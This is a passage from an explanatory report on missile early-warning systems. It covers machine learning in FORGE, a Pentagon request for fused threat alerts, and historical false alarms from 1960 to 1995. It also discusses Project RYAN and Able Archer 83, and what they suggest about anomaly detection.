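That larger system is called FORGE, short for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution. It processes data from SBIRS and is meant to do the same for its successor satellites. A squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted FORGE's second delivery on 23 September 2025. According to Space Operations Command, the delivery added new processing software to hardware that the squadron had accepted in April 2024. FORGE is therefore in use but unfinished, and its developer, SciTec, planned four more major deliveries over the following two years.

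The claim that FORGE uses machine learning comes only from SciTec (2025). Matt McHugh, a SciTec director, said the new software has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the processing. He said this makes the system dramatically more sensitive, so it can detect more missiles, including stealthier ones, sooner and follow them for longer. SciTec does not explain which decisions the learned parts make. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command, which bought the system, mentions AI in its announcement, though both describe FORGE as more accurate and faster. This difference is weak evidence either way, because companies that build such software have an interest in advertising AI and the military may have reasons not to.

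Greater sensitivity can increase the number of false tracks. If a sensor takes ten million readings a day with normally distributed noise, and its software reports any reading more than 5 standard deviations above the average, noise alone will produce about three reports a day. Lowering the threshold to 4 standard deviations would let the software detect a missile 20% dimmer, but noise would then produce about 320 reports a day.

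Software can discard most false detections caused by random noise, because noise rarely lines up into something that moves like a missile. Fires, gas flares, jets and glinting sunlight are harder to discard, because they are real sources that a more sensitive system detects more often. Stengel told C4ISRNET that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. If a more sensitive system produced five times as many false tracks, a filter would have to remove 80% of them just to return to the original number.

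Greater sensitivity can also reduce false tracks, because it lets a system follow an object for longer and collect more readings to tell a missile from a jet. FORGE could therefore, in principle, find dimmer missiles and still raise fewer false tracks. SciTec claims greater sensitivity but gives no figures for false tracks before or after the change, so it is unclear whether they rose or fell.

McHugh also presents SciTec's new ability to keep improving the software while it is in use as an advantage. This helps when a new missile appears, but each update could change the error rates, so a test result describes only the version tested. Hayes reports that the 2011 manual put one office in charge of "strict control" of the warning system's design and procedures, with boards that reviewed changes. Those boards would find changes to learned software harder to review than changes to written rules,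 because retraining the software on new examples can change how it treats old ones.

The next generation of missile-warning satellites should have more sensitive sensors than SBIRS, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), and the first has been ready for launch since January 2026. The Pentagon also plans a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, partly to track hypersonic weapons. Each will last about five years, and the Pentagon will order a new batch every two years.

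Northrop trained its filter on the SBIRS archive. A satellite in low orbit records a launch from a different angle, from much closer and against a different background, so the filter would face a distribution shift. The new sensors will also start without an archive, and the Pentagon may already be replacing them by the time they have built up a good one. Engineers can fill the gap with simulated launches, but false tracks are harder to simulate because engineers would have to guess what will confuse a sensor that has not flown yet.

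### A request for fused alerts

False Track Reduction evaluates one track from one kind of sensor. The Pentagon's planned fusion software, which would merge sensor data with classified intelligence reports, is much more ambitious. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for proposals in September 2026. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping their threat models up to date. The new software should also find patterns that human analysts would miss and predict how a threat will behave.

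The software must display data within five seconds of its arrival, and DIU would prefer two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. DIU wants the confidence-scored alerts to work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process is fully automated. The output would go to operators' screens and directly to other machines.

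The request does not mention nuclear command, and Peck places it in missile defence, where crews have seconds to decide which incoming missile to shoot at, which would explain the time limit. A few seconds hardly matter for a president, since officers already have until the fourth minute of the sequence to judge the satellite data. But some of the same radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, as Hayes notes, so the software's alerts could reach officers responsible for nuclear warning even if DIU did not design it for them.

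DIU sets numerical limits for delay and volume but none for false alarms or misses. It asks for "high-confidence notifications" and favours companies that can demonstrate better accuracy than existing systems. If a company had to choose between waiting for one more radar reading and meeting the five-second limit, only waiting would therefore break a numerical requirement. Tests may not show how that choice affects accuracy, because companies are to demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, presumably without the secret reports it would combine in use.

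Other parts of the request are more reassuring. The software has to show its reasoning and where its data came from, and companies must document their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. A record of sources would be especially valuable in a fusion program. An intelligence report and a radar alert may look like two confirmations even when the report was based on that radar, and an operator who can trace both to the same sensor will know to count them as one. However, tracing them takes longer than five seconds, and an automated process would have no operator to do it.

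### China and Russia

China's warning satellites are newer than America's. According to a summary of the Pentagon's latest assessment by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China also has large ground radars that can probably detect missiles thousands of kilometres away.

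Those times are not much longer than the American ones in Blair's account, and they matter because China may be planning to launch before incoming warheads land. According to the same summary's estimate, China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles that are very likely meant for this strategy, called "early warning counterstrike". China would then have to decide whether to launch while the alarm was still only a sensor report, whereas a country that planned to retaliate only after being hit could wait to see whether the alarm was false.

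The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes China as accelerating its development of military AI in general. That does not establish whether China uses machine learning to screen launch detections, and the published times for its satellites do not show how often the satellites produce false tracks. If China wants a learned filter, it will have fewer years of its own data to train one on than the United States, which has had infrared satellites in orbit since 1970.

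Information on Russia is even vaguer. The Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* confirms that Russia operates missile-warning satellites, but doesn't say how many work or how much of the Earth they cover. It describes Russian space technology as declining because of funding shortfalls and international isolation, with 17 launches in 2025 compared with an average of at least 26 a year between 1995 and 2015. American defence officials quoted by GAO say Russia is reinvigorating its space capabilities, including weapons against satellites. Both accounts could be true, since a country can build such weapons while its warning satellites age.

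It is also unclear from these assessments whether Russia uses machine learning in its warning system. If its satellites do have gaps in coverage, better software would not close them, because software can only sort what a sensor has detected. With such gaps, Russian officers would have to rely more on ground radars and would have less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

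## Recorded false alarms of missile attack

The fullest public records of false missile alarms cover the United States in 1979 and 1980. In June 1980, false displays of incoming missiles sent American bomber crews to their aircraft twice in one week, and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts the conferences that NORAD and the other command posts had held over the previous 18 months.

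### How far the alarms went

| Type of conference | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 3,703 | Seven a day |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 147 | Two a week |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | One every four or five months |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | Never |

Routine conferences dealt with harmless detections and with changes to the sensors that might produce strange readings. Only one in 37 of the conferences on possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 999 missile display conferences that Barrett and colleagues cite for 1977 to 1983 must also be those on possible threats, since there were far more routine conferences than that. Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear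 War?* counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level.

Computer errors were a tiny share of all these events but a large share of the serious ones. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though it had kept no records of this before June 1980. At that rate, there would have been three to five errors in 18 months, and two of them led to threat assessment conferences. Thousands of sensor detections led to only two more conferences. One likely reason is that officers see odd sensor readings every day and recognize them, while a computer error can appear on the screen as a finished warning. Fusion software would work at this later stage, after the sensors have reported.

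The two conferences that began with sensor reports show how the ordinary checks worked. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that a West Coast radar had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

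Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the event, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet object was looking less likely as the cause, and that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. If the senators are right, the software failed to make that distinction.

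In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands to train its crews. Early in one missile's flight, the places it might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a declassified White House memo published by the National Security Archive, officers held a conference to assess the threat and ended it after five minutes, when they established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then American bomber forces had changed their readiness and the president's emergency command plane had started moving.

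### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland detected echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Officers quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). There is no known change in the readiness of nuclear forces in response.

The moon is about 384,000 km away, so a radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A radar that sends pulses more often than that can match the moon's echo to a later pulse and calculate that the object is only a few thousand kilometres away. This probably caused the false alarm in Greenland. The United States did not yet have infrared warning satellites to check the radar against, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack on North America hard to believe.

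### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles) showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had entered the live warning system.

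NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, the computer or both had caused the false alarm, and later acknowledged that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the familiar story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before the incident, but had not received the funding.

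The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on the NORAD display. Officers could make these checks because some sensors sent their data directly to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computer.

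Brown says officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to become confident that no attack was under way. (A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way, probably because the word "no" was left out by mistake.) Either figure leaves little time before the ninth minute, when the president's briefing begins in Blair's timeline.

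Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces received orders to raise their alert.

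Brown had direct access to the officers involved, but also an interest in reassuring the president. According to the State Department's document collection *National Security Policy*, one White House aide called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" that made it impossible to work out what had happened. Hart and Goldwater report that until after the June 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. If the officer followed those instructions in November, bomber crews should have gone to their aircraft, which is another reason to doubt the memo. But Brown readily told Carter in June 1980 that bomber crews had started their engines, so it is not obvious why he would have hidden the same thing seven months earlier.

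### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and caused no alert.

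The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what happened on 3 June.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | It orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
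| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 long-range missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The bomber alert ends |

*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) says officers recognised the error within two or three minutes, much sooner than this timeline suggests. The direct sensor displays showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens were correct throughout because they received their data by another route. This helped NORAD judge the alarm, but it also kept NORAD from seeing the false messages it was sending.

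Forces continued to react after officers knew the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But when such a conference was called, standard procedures also required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command plane taxied into position but did not take off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

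NORAD then changed its software to recognise the error if it happened again. On 6 June, NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault when false displays appeared again despite the change. Bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Engineers later blamed the chip, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

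### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom rang again and told him that no other warning system had detected a launch.

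Gates linked the story to the exercise-data alarm of November 1979, and the National Security Archive repeated that date in 2012. Documents released in 2020 point to 3 June 1980, and an updated version of *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) changed the date. Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie". The numbers also fit June better. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, which add up to 2,220, while the November display showed 1,400. Kimball's updated essay still attributes the June alarm to simulation software, which caused the November one.

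If the new date is right, Brzezinski may have been preparing to recommend retaliation when the people watching the screens no longer believed the data. The count of 2,020 appeared six minutes into the alarm, and according to Brown, officers had by then known for several minutes that the data were false. However, Brzezinski told Gates the story from memory, and the exact times of the calls are uncertain.

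### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported the warnings as a false alarm. Soviet nuclear forces are not known to have changed their readiness.

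Petrov later explained, as quoted by Kimball, that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." No other sensors had confirmed the attack, and none did later. But Soviet ground radars could not have detected missiles from the American Midwest until well into their flight, so at first the lack of radar evidence was of very little use to him. He had to decide mainly on the basis of the small number of missiles and his distrust of a new system.

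Petrov's reasoning was sound for a deliberate all-out attack, but less so for an accidental launch or a small strike against the Soviet leadership. It also would not have helped in November 1979, when the display showed roughly the number of missiles an officer would expect in a real war. How much depended on Petrov alone is uncertain. If the Soviet system already sent automated alerts straight to the leadership, as Hruby and Miller say Russia's does, his superiors could have seen this alert even if he had not passed it on.

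### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large four-stage rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the aurora. Russian radar operators thought it might be the start of an American nuclear attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators.

President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the launch had prompted him to activate the portable system for communicating with his nuclear forces. These forces reportedly spent about eight minutes on high alert. The alert ended after the radars had tracked the rocket long enough to show that it was not heading for Russia. This alarm reached the president, higher up the chain of command than any of the American alarms. Much of the evidence for that is Yeltsin's own statement, which does not show how seriously he considered retaliation.

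### Would a trained classifier have helped?

None of these warning systems used a modern trained classifier, so the answers in the last column are inferences.

| Type of cause | Alarms | Likely effect of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor physics | Moon (1960), sunlight (1983) | Could prevent a repeat, but probably not the first alarm |
| Wrong data entering the system | Simulated attack (November 1979) | Would probably accept the data and might make the alarm more convincing |
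| Hardware fault | Chip (May and June 1980) | Would miss the error |
| Real object, misidentified | Rocket body (October 1979, probably), Soviet training launch (March 1980), research rocket (1995) | Could prevent some alarms, but is least reliable on new types of rocket |

A classifier can easily learn to recognize moonrise and reflected sunlight from examples, but the Greenland radar and the Soviet satellites were both new, so engineers would have had little real data for training. A classifier trained mostly on simulated launches could have rated the sunlight in 1983 as a likely launch, and Petrov would have had a second machine result to dispute. Engineers could have added the first alarm to the training data afterward. They would not have needed machine learning for the moon, because its position is known years in advance and a written rule can exclude it.

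The 1979 simulation would probably have been the worst case for a classifier. Its designers wanted it to resemble a Soviet attack, and since there is no real attack to learn from, a classifier would have to learn from similar simulations. It might therefore have been more confident about this alarm than about any other. The effective check was to compare the display with data from the sensors themselves. Software could do this automatically, provided it received the sensor data by a separate route from the display.

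In June 1980, a classifier working on sensor tracks would have correctly found no missiles, but the faulty chip would still have added the 2s afterwards. An anomaly detector monitoring the outgoing messages might have noticed the strange numbers. NORAD chose a simpler remedy, an error-checking code that detects when a message has changed during transmission. Officers became suspicious partly because different screens showed different numbers. Fusion software at the receiving end could have made the problem harder to spot by merging those numbers into one estimate.

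Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that a computer mistake at a radar in the American interior had caused a seven-minute threat assessment conference in June 1978. Officers doubted the alarm from the start, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and other sensors should already have detected the missiles. A classifier that examined only the radar's own track could not have checked the alarm against those other sensors.

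Classifiers are most likely to help when a real object causes the alarm, as the modern filter for false satellite tracks suggests, but they still have limits. The track of the March 1980 missile was ambiguous partly because the sensors had observed so little of its flight, and a classifier could not have supplied the missing measurements. The 1995 rocket was larger than those the Norwegian site usually launched, so a classifier might have matched it to a submarine missile. Giving the radar crew the launch notice would have been more dependable.

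### How close did they come to war?

Hart and Goldwater reject the idea that the June 1980 alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. They write that "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the computer's error before anyone took any irreversible action. Brown adds that starting the bombers' engines protected the aircraft from destruction on the ground and did not begin an attack. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, a far higher state of readiness. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that there was no serious risk of a mistaken launch, since the computer was only a "burglar alarm" and had no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

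Others think luck played a large part. A scientist at a congressional research office said of the 1979 alarm that the military computer network "came damn close to taking the country with it", according to UPI (2019). Wright argues that officers doubted the warning partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had failed or the radars had detected unrelated launches. In work summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious political crisis, could have made commanders more likely to launch bombers, or worse.

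The coincidence Sagan describes is possible but not very likely. If conferences were spread evenly over the 18 months, the chance that a conference on a possible threat would begin in any given half-hour was about 0.6%, and the chance that a routine one would was about 13%. An officer checking the sensor screens during the June 1980 alarm could easily have found some activity on them, though probably nothing like a mass attack.

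Low tension is a plausible explanation for the good outcomes in November 1979 and January 1995. It is a poor one for June 1980, six months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it does not explain 1983 at all. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and while Soviet intelligence, under Project RYAN, was looking for signs of a Western first strike. Human checks can clearly work in tense periods, but the errors in 1980 and 1983 were unusually easy to doubt, because the first produced inconsistent numbers and the second showed only five missiles.

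The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 tested few independent safeguards. In both cases, officers relied mainly on direct sensor displays that bypassed the faulty computer or message device. If those displays had failed or been ambiguous, the officers would have had to rely much more on their own judgement. The evidence suggests that the United States was still several steps from a launch, but the first of those steps depended heavily on the good design decision to give officers those direct displays.

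In November 1979 Brown told Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a similar incident, and that the episode was reassuring overall. After the June alarms he wrote that his confidence in the computer system had weakened further and that the situation was "very serious". He also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms would not cause officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could respond properly to a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of false data.

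In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom called for an outside commission to investigate. He also called for forces and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having only the five or ten minutes that NORAD provided. Being able to wait would make a false alarm less dangerous even if the computers were no more reliable.

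### Why these cases cannot give an accident rate

Suppose we count five serious alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, none of which led to a launch. Five cases are too few to estimate how likely such an alarm is to cause one. If each had the same independent chance of causing a launch, that chance could have been as high as 45% and there would still have been a 5% probability that none of the five did. The same record is also consistent with a chance of one in a million.

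Even the number of alarms is uncertain. The United States recorded an average of 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year in the 18 months to June 1980, but only 0.9 a year from 1977 to 1983. In October 1979, Odom wrote that alerts at the lowest level reached him two or three times a year, which would mean 14 to 21 from 1977 to 1983 if he meant the same kind of conference. Routine conferences rose from 129 a month in 1979 to 360 a month in the first half of 1980, so the rate was not constant even over this short period. One fault caused the displays of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, which could reasonably count as one alarm or three.

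Secrecy makes the known cases a poor sample. The public did not know about the 28 May alarm until 2012, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) brought Odom's experience of the October 1979 alarm to wider notice more than forty years later. Alarms that led to aircraft taking off were much more likely to reach the newspapers than ones that officers dismissed quietly. No comparable conference counts are public for the Soviet Union, Russia or China.

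The systems have also changed. After 1980, NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Those changes should make the same failures less likely, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Software that learns from data would bring new types of error, and alarms caused by a moonrise or a broken chip provide almost no evidence of how often those errors would occur.

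## Cases in which ordinary activity was read as a threat

A warning can be false even when every observation behind it is correct. The best-known example is Project RYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Most of what its agents reported, such as lights on late in a ministry, was probably real. The difficulty was interpreting it, as it is when software flags an empty garrison.

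### The signs RYAN collected

RYAN is an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the programme to senior officers in May 1981. Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and feared a "decapitation" strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. The United States was also preparing to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. Tactical warning would leave very little time to respond to such missiles, so the KGB looked for strategic warning instead.

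Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, worked on it with the KGB from 1981 to 1989. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 pages of East German documents in translation. The most complete list of signs is a KGB catalogue from November 1984, available online in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Its 292 indicators cover politics, military activity, intelligence work, civil defence and the economy.

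In February 1983, the KGB instructed its London office to count the cars and lit windows at government buildings, both during and outside working hours. It also told officers to watch blood-donation centres and the price of blood, although British donors give blood for free, and to report any mass slaughter of cattle. The KGB reasoned that a government expecting nuclear war might keep its officials at work overnight and stockpile blood and meat.

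### Reports from people who doubted them

The best-known account of the collection comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He said the London office had to report on the indicators every two weeks, though he and his colleagues did not believe the West was planning an attack. Headquarters had asked for alarming signs, and an officer who kept finding none would have seemed idle or blind to the danger, so they reported whatever signs they had. The reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

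Gordievsky is only one witness, and historians have relied heavily on him. But the incentive he describes is plausible, because a junior officer could report a lit window at little risk, while telling Moscow that its premise was wrong could have put his career in danger.

### What the computer calculated

RYAN also had a computer model, usually called VRYAN in American documents. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* says the KGB created it in 1979 to assess the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The fullest public description is in a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which reviews intelligence work for the American president. According to the report, the model was meant to measure the balance of power between the two sides "objectively" and warn Soviet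 leaders if their country became so weak by comparison that attacking first might be justified.

The model measured how vulnerable the Soviet Union was, and its results were used as information about what Washington might do. These are separate tasks, linked by an assumption that the United States would be more likely to attack if it became much stronger.

The model's database had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the PFIAB report, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. Soviet experts based these elements on factors they thought had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB believed the Soviet Union needed a score of at least 60 to be safe, and by 1984 its score had reportedly dropped to 45.

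Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score could fall without any change in the Soviet Union. If Soviet strength had stayed the same while American strength grew by a third, the score would have gone from 60 to

60 / 1.333 ≈ 45

An economic boom could have contributed to such a drop even if no American unit had moved. The score also depended on the weights, which nobody could check against real cases because no nuclear power had ever attacked another.

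Computer analysis had contributed to Soviet pessimism before the agents started counting windows. According to the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer's study *A Cold War Conundrum*, the KGB used a program that was already several years old to prepare an estimate of world trends in early 1981. The result was that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. It is much less clear how the KGB later combined its agents' reports with the model's score. In a note on talks with KGB experts in August 1984, the Stasi (1984) described a newly developed system for detecting preparations for a first strike, so the method was apparently still changing three years after Andropov's announcement.

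### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It ended on 11 November, less than seven weeks after Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false.

Able Archer came at the end of a months-long series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In an earlier part of the series, the United States moved about 19,000 troops and 1,500 tons of cargo to Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The National Security Archive lists several features that an observer could have mistaken for preparations for war:

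- The troops crossed in 170 flights that kept radio silence.
- Commands moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one.
- Staff tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, which included consulting cells in Washington and London.
- People taking part sometimes called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes" by mistake.

PFIAB also found that, before the exercise began, messages had moved NATO forces, on paper only, from normal readiness through a series of alert phases. Someone who intercepted the messages without knowing they were part of an exercise could have concluded that NATO was going to war.

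American intelligence recorded a great deal of Soviet military activity in response, including newly deployed weapons and strike forces, according to the National Security Archive. The main units involved were the 4th Air Army in Poland and fighter-bomber units in East Germany. Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, later wrote that the units in East Germany had orders to arm some of their aircraft with nuclear weapons and keep those aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes.

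Perroots saw signs of this alert at the time and advised against a matching Western alert. The Soviet alert ended after the exercise did. PFIAB thought the officers in charge had made the right choice, but had acted on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened the Soviets might be.

### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

American intelligence agencies reviewed the Soviet behaviour in May and August 1984 and concluded that Soviet leaders did not "perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States", according to The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?*. On that view, Moscow's talk of war was largely propaganda, meant partly to turn West Europeans against the new American missiles.

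PFIAB disagreed in 1990. It said the evidence had never supported such a categorical conclusion, and that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the United States would use Able Archer as cover for a real attack. The board's access to secret intelligence gives its view some weight, but censors removed much of its section on Able Archer, so outsiders cannot check how strong that intelligence was.

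Nate Jones, who edited the National Security Archive's collection on the crisis, is among those who think the danger was real. History News Network's *1983* summarises some of the Soviet testimony he collected. General Valentin Varennikov wrote in his memoirs that in 1983 the Soviet military prepared to strike first if it learned that an American attack was imminent. Other commanders remembered the period as the most tense since the Cuban Missile Crisis. Just after Able Archer, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO exercises were "becoming increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2018).

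This evidence does not show that anyone in Moscow believed an attack was coming that week. Varennikov's plan was conditional, and a military may prepare for an attack it considers unlikely. Ustinov had a political reason to make NATO's exercises sound reckless. Jones cites a Soviet strategist who recalled frightening moments in 1983 but thought the KGB had exaggerated the threat because its officers were "generally incompetent in military affairs". Jones also acknowledges that documents on Soviet war preparations are sparse.

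More recent work on the East German files has strengthened the sceptics' case. It suggests that RYAN began in 1979 as a way to try out computers in intelligence analysis, did not become operational until 1984, and may never have worked fully. If so, it could not have reported an attack in November 1983. The surviving documents fit this account, since the Stasi's note on the new system and the catalogue of 292 indicators both date from 1984. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles also argued, from Eastern bloc archives, that the war scare over Able Archer was largely a myth.

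This scholarship weakens the claim that RYAN nearly caused a war more than the claim that Soviet commanders were worried. The air units went on alert whether or not the KGB's computer was running. But an alert can be a precaution. A commander who put the chance of attack at 1% might still arm some aircraft, because doing so took little effort and being caught unprepared would have been disastrous. The alert is therefore weak evidence of how likely Soviet leaders thought an attack was, and the public evidence as a whole does not settle the question.

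### What carries over to anomaly detection

Even if the KGB never raised an alarm over Able Archer, RYAN is still a useful comparison, though a weaker one, because the programme had design problems that a modern warning system could share.

The KGB chose its indicators by imagining what a government would do before a nuclear attack. It could not test them, because there had never been a Western nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. People who choose which garrisons and vehicle counts to feed into an anomaly detector face the same problem, and collecting more indicators does not solve it. Suppose that each of the 292 had a 5% chance of looking unusual in any given fortnight for harmless reasons. Headquarters would then expect

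292 × 0.05 ≈ 15

unusual signs in every two-weekly report, in complete peace. An official who wanted to find a pattern in 15 signs usually could.

The KGB also needed a baseline for its counts of cars and lit windows. Its officers started counting during a period of high tension, so their baseline may have reflected unusual years. NATO held the Able Archer exercise every autumn, and a detector trained on earlier years would have treated it as normal. But the 1983 exercise used new procedures, which the detector could correctly have flagged as unusual. Data from earlier exercises could not have shown that planners made the changes because they wanted more realistic training.

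Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, affected collection as well as analysis. It can also lower the likelihood ratio of each report. Suppose a careful officer would send an alarming report in 90% of the fortnights before an attack and 30% of ordinary ones. Each report would then triple the odds of an attack, and three independent reports would multiply them by 27. Now suppose that pressure from headquarters raises the second figure to 80%. Three reports would multiply the odds by only

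(0.9 / 0.8)³ ≈ 1.4

Headquarters would receive far more alarming reports, each worth much less, and might not know that their value had changed. (The percentages are invented.)

Officials can also get more false alarms from software by ordering more images of places they already suspect. If each image of a garrison has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, one image a day will produce a false flag about every three years. If officials grow nervous and order 15 images a day, they will get one roughly every ten weeks, assuming the errors are independent. Unless analysts allow for the extra images, the site will seem to have become more suspicious just when officials started worrying about it.

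Missing context did the most damage when someone else knew an innocent explanation for a sign. By Gordievsky's account, KGB headquarters told its offices during Able Archer that American bases had gone on alert. They had not, but many had tightened security after a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October. An anomaly detector that counted guards and roadblocks would have flagged the same change, and analysts would have needed the news from Lebanon to explain it. Moscow's most useful source was perhaps Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, who says he reported that no attack was being prepared, which is the kind of information satellites cannot supply.

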